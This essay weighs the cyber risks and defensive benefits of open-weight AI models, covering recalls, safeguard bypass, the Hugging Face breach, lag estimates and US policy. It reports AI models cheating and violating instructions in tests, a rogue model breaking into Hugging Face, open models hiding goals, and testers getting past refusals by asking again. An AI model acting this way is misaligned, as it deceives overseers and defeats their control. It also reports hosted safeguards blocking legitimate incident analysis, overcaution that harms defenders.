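A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor or shut down copies that others run, and criminals may value that privacy more than having the best model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that with an open model like Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a gang could manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks, stay there and extend their access. A company hosting those agents might notice them and close the account, but no provider monitors agents that the gang runs on its own server.

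The safeguards on open models are also easy to bypass. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the next version, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did this research, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with other open models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, the testers just asked again a few times.

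These arguments are all about misuse. The argument about rogue AI doesn't depend on how many people would abuse the model, because one surviving copy may be enough to defeat a recall.

Supporters of publishing can reply that defenders would have far more copies of the model, and far more chips to run them on, than a rogue AI in hiding. This reply is good if the rogue copy is an exception, such as one that somebody deliberately trained to misbehave, but poor if the fault is in the published weights, because the defenders' copies would have it too.

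Mild signs of such faults have already appeared. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 also violated instructions in tests by the security company Irregular. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over somewhat similar behaviour, but Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3.

### What defenders get from open models

AISI also describes benefits of open models. An organisation can run one privately, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for the computing. It can also rely on the model, since no provider can change or retire it.

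According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive tools, not only customers of a few closed-model companies. Some Western companies also publish such tools. Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

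The same article describes a disagreement about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each point seems right for some victims. A large software company can use a new model almost as soon as a gang can, while a hospital may have to wait for a supplier to update its equipment.

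Open weights also let outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. Some safety research requires this, including some of AISI's and the work that led to abliteration. With a closed model, the developer can limit what outsiders see, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only one week of the Hugging Face incident.

This benefit applies to rogue AI as well as misuse, since researchers with the weights can look for signs of hidden goals. But if they find any after publication, nobody can recall the model. A developer can get much of the benefit more safely by giving selected auditors full access before publishing the weights.

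### What GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face

The main example of an open model helping a defender comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's security team first tried to analyse the attackers' log with leading models behind commercial APIs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

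The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. Hugging Face reports that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in the log left its systems.

Some accounts credit GLM-5.2 with more than analysis. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) appeared under a headline saying that GLM-5.2 had contained the rogue OpenAI model. OpenAI also wrote that Hugging Face was using open-source models for containment and for reconstructing the attack. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis, not with detecting or ending the intrusion.

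Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, concedes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it before an emergency.

The episode is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose provider can't refuse the work, but weaker evidence that everyone needs to be able to download one. A closed model licensed to run on Hugging Face's own servers could have done the same job if the developer had relaxed its refusals for security work. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes another option, in which the customer of a hosted service sends proof of who it is and where its logs came from, so that the provider can grant a narrow exception. This would address the problem Hugging Face had, though OpenMined has an interest in the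 idea because it develops technology for this purpose.

These arrangements take time to set up, however. A small firm that discovers an attack on a Saturday night may have no licence or approved account, but it can download and run an open model immediately if it has a big enough machine.

GLM-5.2 was probably also much weaker than the prototype that carried out most of the attack. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months before the break-in. So a published model can be useful to defenders even if it is much less capable than the best closed models. This is a reason to publish models of about this level, but not necessarily the most capable ones.

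### Who controls the off switch

Some supporters of open weights worry less about attackers than about whoever controls the closed models. In June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access, American organisations using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it for two weeks.

A month later, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reported that officials had started deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC's two sources were anonymous, and a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. If the report is right, officials could give the best defences to their allies and withhold them from critics.

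Published weights are a strong protection against a government switching off a critic's defences, since no order can disable every copy. OpenMined cites reporting that government pressure is pushing some developers towards open weights for this reason. But published weights protect equally well against a justified recall, such as an order to shut down a rogue AI running on the same weights.

A developer could compromise by licensing copies to many independent holders, such as hospitals, utilities and security companies in several countries. One government would find it hard to disable every copy, and the developer would still know who had the model. But the risk of a leak would grow with each new holder. Mistral's model was put online by a single employee of one customer.

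Open models free defenders from other people's decisions only for a while. Defenders could keep using GLM-5.2 forever, but they would need a newer model as attackers got better ones, and someone would have to agree to publish it. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable systems, according to OpenMined.

### Whether one more open model adds much risk

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Anthropic made a marginal-risk argument in June, when it objected that Fable 5's jailbreak revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find. Developers who publish weights can likewise argue that a new open model adds little risk if similar ones are already available.

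*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) defends a bold claim Lambert had made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Claude Mythos in April. Lambert argued that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.ai published it.

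A wave of critical vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", then hit widely used software. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Lambert's remaining argument is that finding a flaw is only one of several steps an attacker has to complete to do harm.

A quiet month is not strong evidence of safety, because intruders often stay hidden for longer than that and people will be able to use GLM-5.3 for years. A rise in reported vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret, because defenders use AI to find flaws too, and the rise may partly reflect their success. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos.

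A developer can more easily justify a release by its marginal risk if others have already released similar models. GLM-5.3 was more capable at hacking than any earlier open model, so Z.ai could not argue that an equally capable one was already available. The next developer can make that argument by pointing to GLM-5.3. Özcan and colleagues saw this "moving target" problem in OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss.

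The argument is also much weaker for rogue AI, because two models can be equally good at hacking but differ in whether they obey their users. If ten obedient models are already open, an eleventh that secretly pursues its own goals adds a new danger, even if its abilities are ordinary. A developer relying on marginal risk should compare the models' behaviour as well as their abilities.

### How far behind open models are

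How much a recall can reduce misuse depends partly on how soon an equally capable open model appears. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, make a similar comparison for hacking.

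Other estimates vary. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) average the general gap since January. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests, some of them private.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, on the same day | 177 days |
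| Edwards and Emberson | Average general ability from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too short. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so an open model may look closer to the best closed ones than it is. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

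Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on a home graphics card reach the level of the best AI within a year. By then, pressure on hosting companies would do little to stop people from using a model of that level.

### How long a recall stays useful

The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how to estimate how long a recall could delay attackers. Anthropic withdrew the model on June 12. On November 4, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, became public. So even if the government had kept Fable 5 offline permanently, it would have denied attackers a model of that general level for at most 145 days.

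How far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August, about 11 weeks after Fable 5's launch. But on Epoch's broader index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 only matched closed models from before Fable 5.

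A head start of a few months can help defenders if they use it. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, Anthropic had concluded that attackers had access to a similarly capable model, GLM-5.3. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software maker fixes it and users install the fix.

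Fixes can even help attackers for a while, because makers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to do this with the Firefox browser. The model produced working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. According to Lambert, one let an attacker copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited a particular website. Installing every update promptly therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Software makers need to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

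So the time is probably enough for browser makers and cloud companies that have already started preparing, but too short for factories with old control software or for vaccine makers.

A recall may also lengthen the gap slightly. Anthropic says that other developers have sent Claude huge numbers of requests in order to copy its abilities (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). They can't do this once a model is offline, though they may already have collected enough answers.

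All of this concerns misuse, where one capable model can replace another. If a developer withdraws a closed model because it is pursuing its own goals, an equally capable open model would undo the recall only if it had the same fault. That could happen if such faults tend to appear at a certain level of ability, and then nobody could recall the open model.

### The US debate on restricting open weights

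The US government has mostly encouraged open weights. OpenMined notes that in 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting them, without ruling out restrictions later, and that the 2025 AI Action Plan called them geostrategic assets. An executive order in June 2026 set up a nominally voluntary review of the most capable models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House planned in August to exempt open models from this review. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the US government might later review an open model that made a breakthrough. Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders couldn't be sure which models it covered.

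The exemption is backwards for recall, because the government would examine models that their developers can still withdraw and skip those that nobody can. Officials could argue that open models add little extra risk, since the best American one is about six months behind. But a review after a breakthrough is useful only if it happens before the developer publishes the weights.

The most capable open models are Chinese, and some American analysts see them as a threat. *Red Lines (2026)*, a report on China's advanced AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful open-weight systems. Zhou found in mid-October that the US government had not put any of them on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for allegedly copying American models. Narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, seemed more likely.

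By November, officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule was meant to discourage companies from relying on the models while avoiding new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing.

A ban would be a poor substitute for a recall. It would take GLM-5.2 away from law-abiding American defenders, including a company in Hugging Face's position, but criminals and people abroad would keep their copies. A disclosure rule wouldn't stop criminals either, but it could help if a Chinese model turned out to be dangerous to its own users, because officials would know which companies to warn.

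Developers' opinions tend to match their business interests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open models that nearly match the best models at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks a world dominated by open weights could be "a dystopian hellscape" (quoted by Krywko, 2026, in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). But OpenAI has published weights itself. Fasano and colleagues, at Anthropic, criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

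Z.ai accepts that its model is dangerous enough to need some care. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the safeguards and gave selected security partners access. This was a sensible precaution, but two weeks is far less than the five months Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview.

Amazon's warning to officials preceded the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June. On December 1, Amazon itself published the weights of Ergo, which scores about the same as Fable 5 on Raschka's index. A general score is weak evidence of hacking ability, and Ergo may be much less dangerous. But if researchers find a serious jailbreak in Ergo, Amazon won't be able to take it offline in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.
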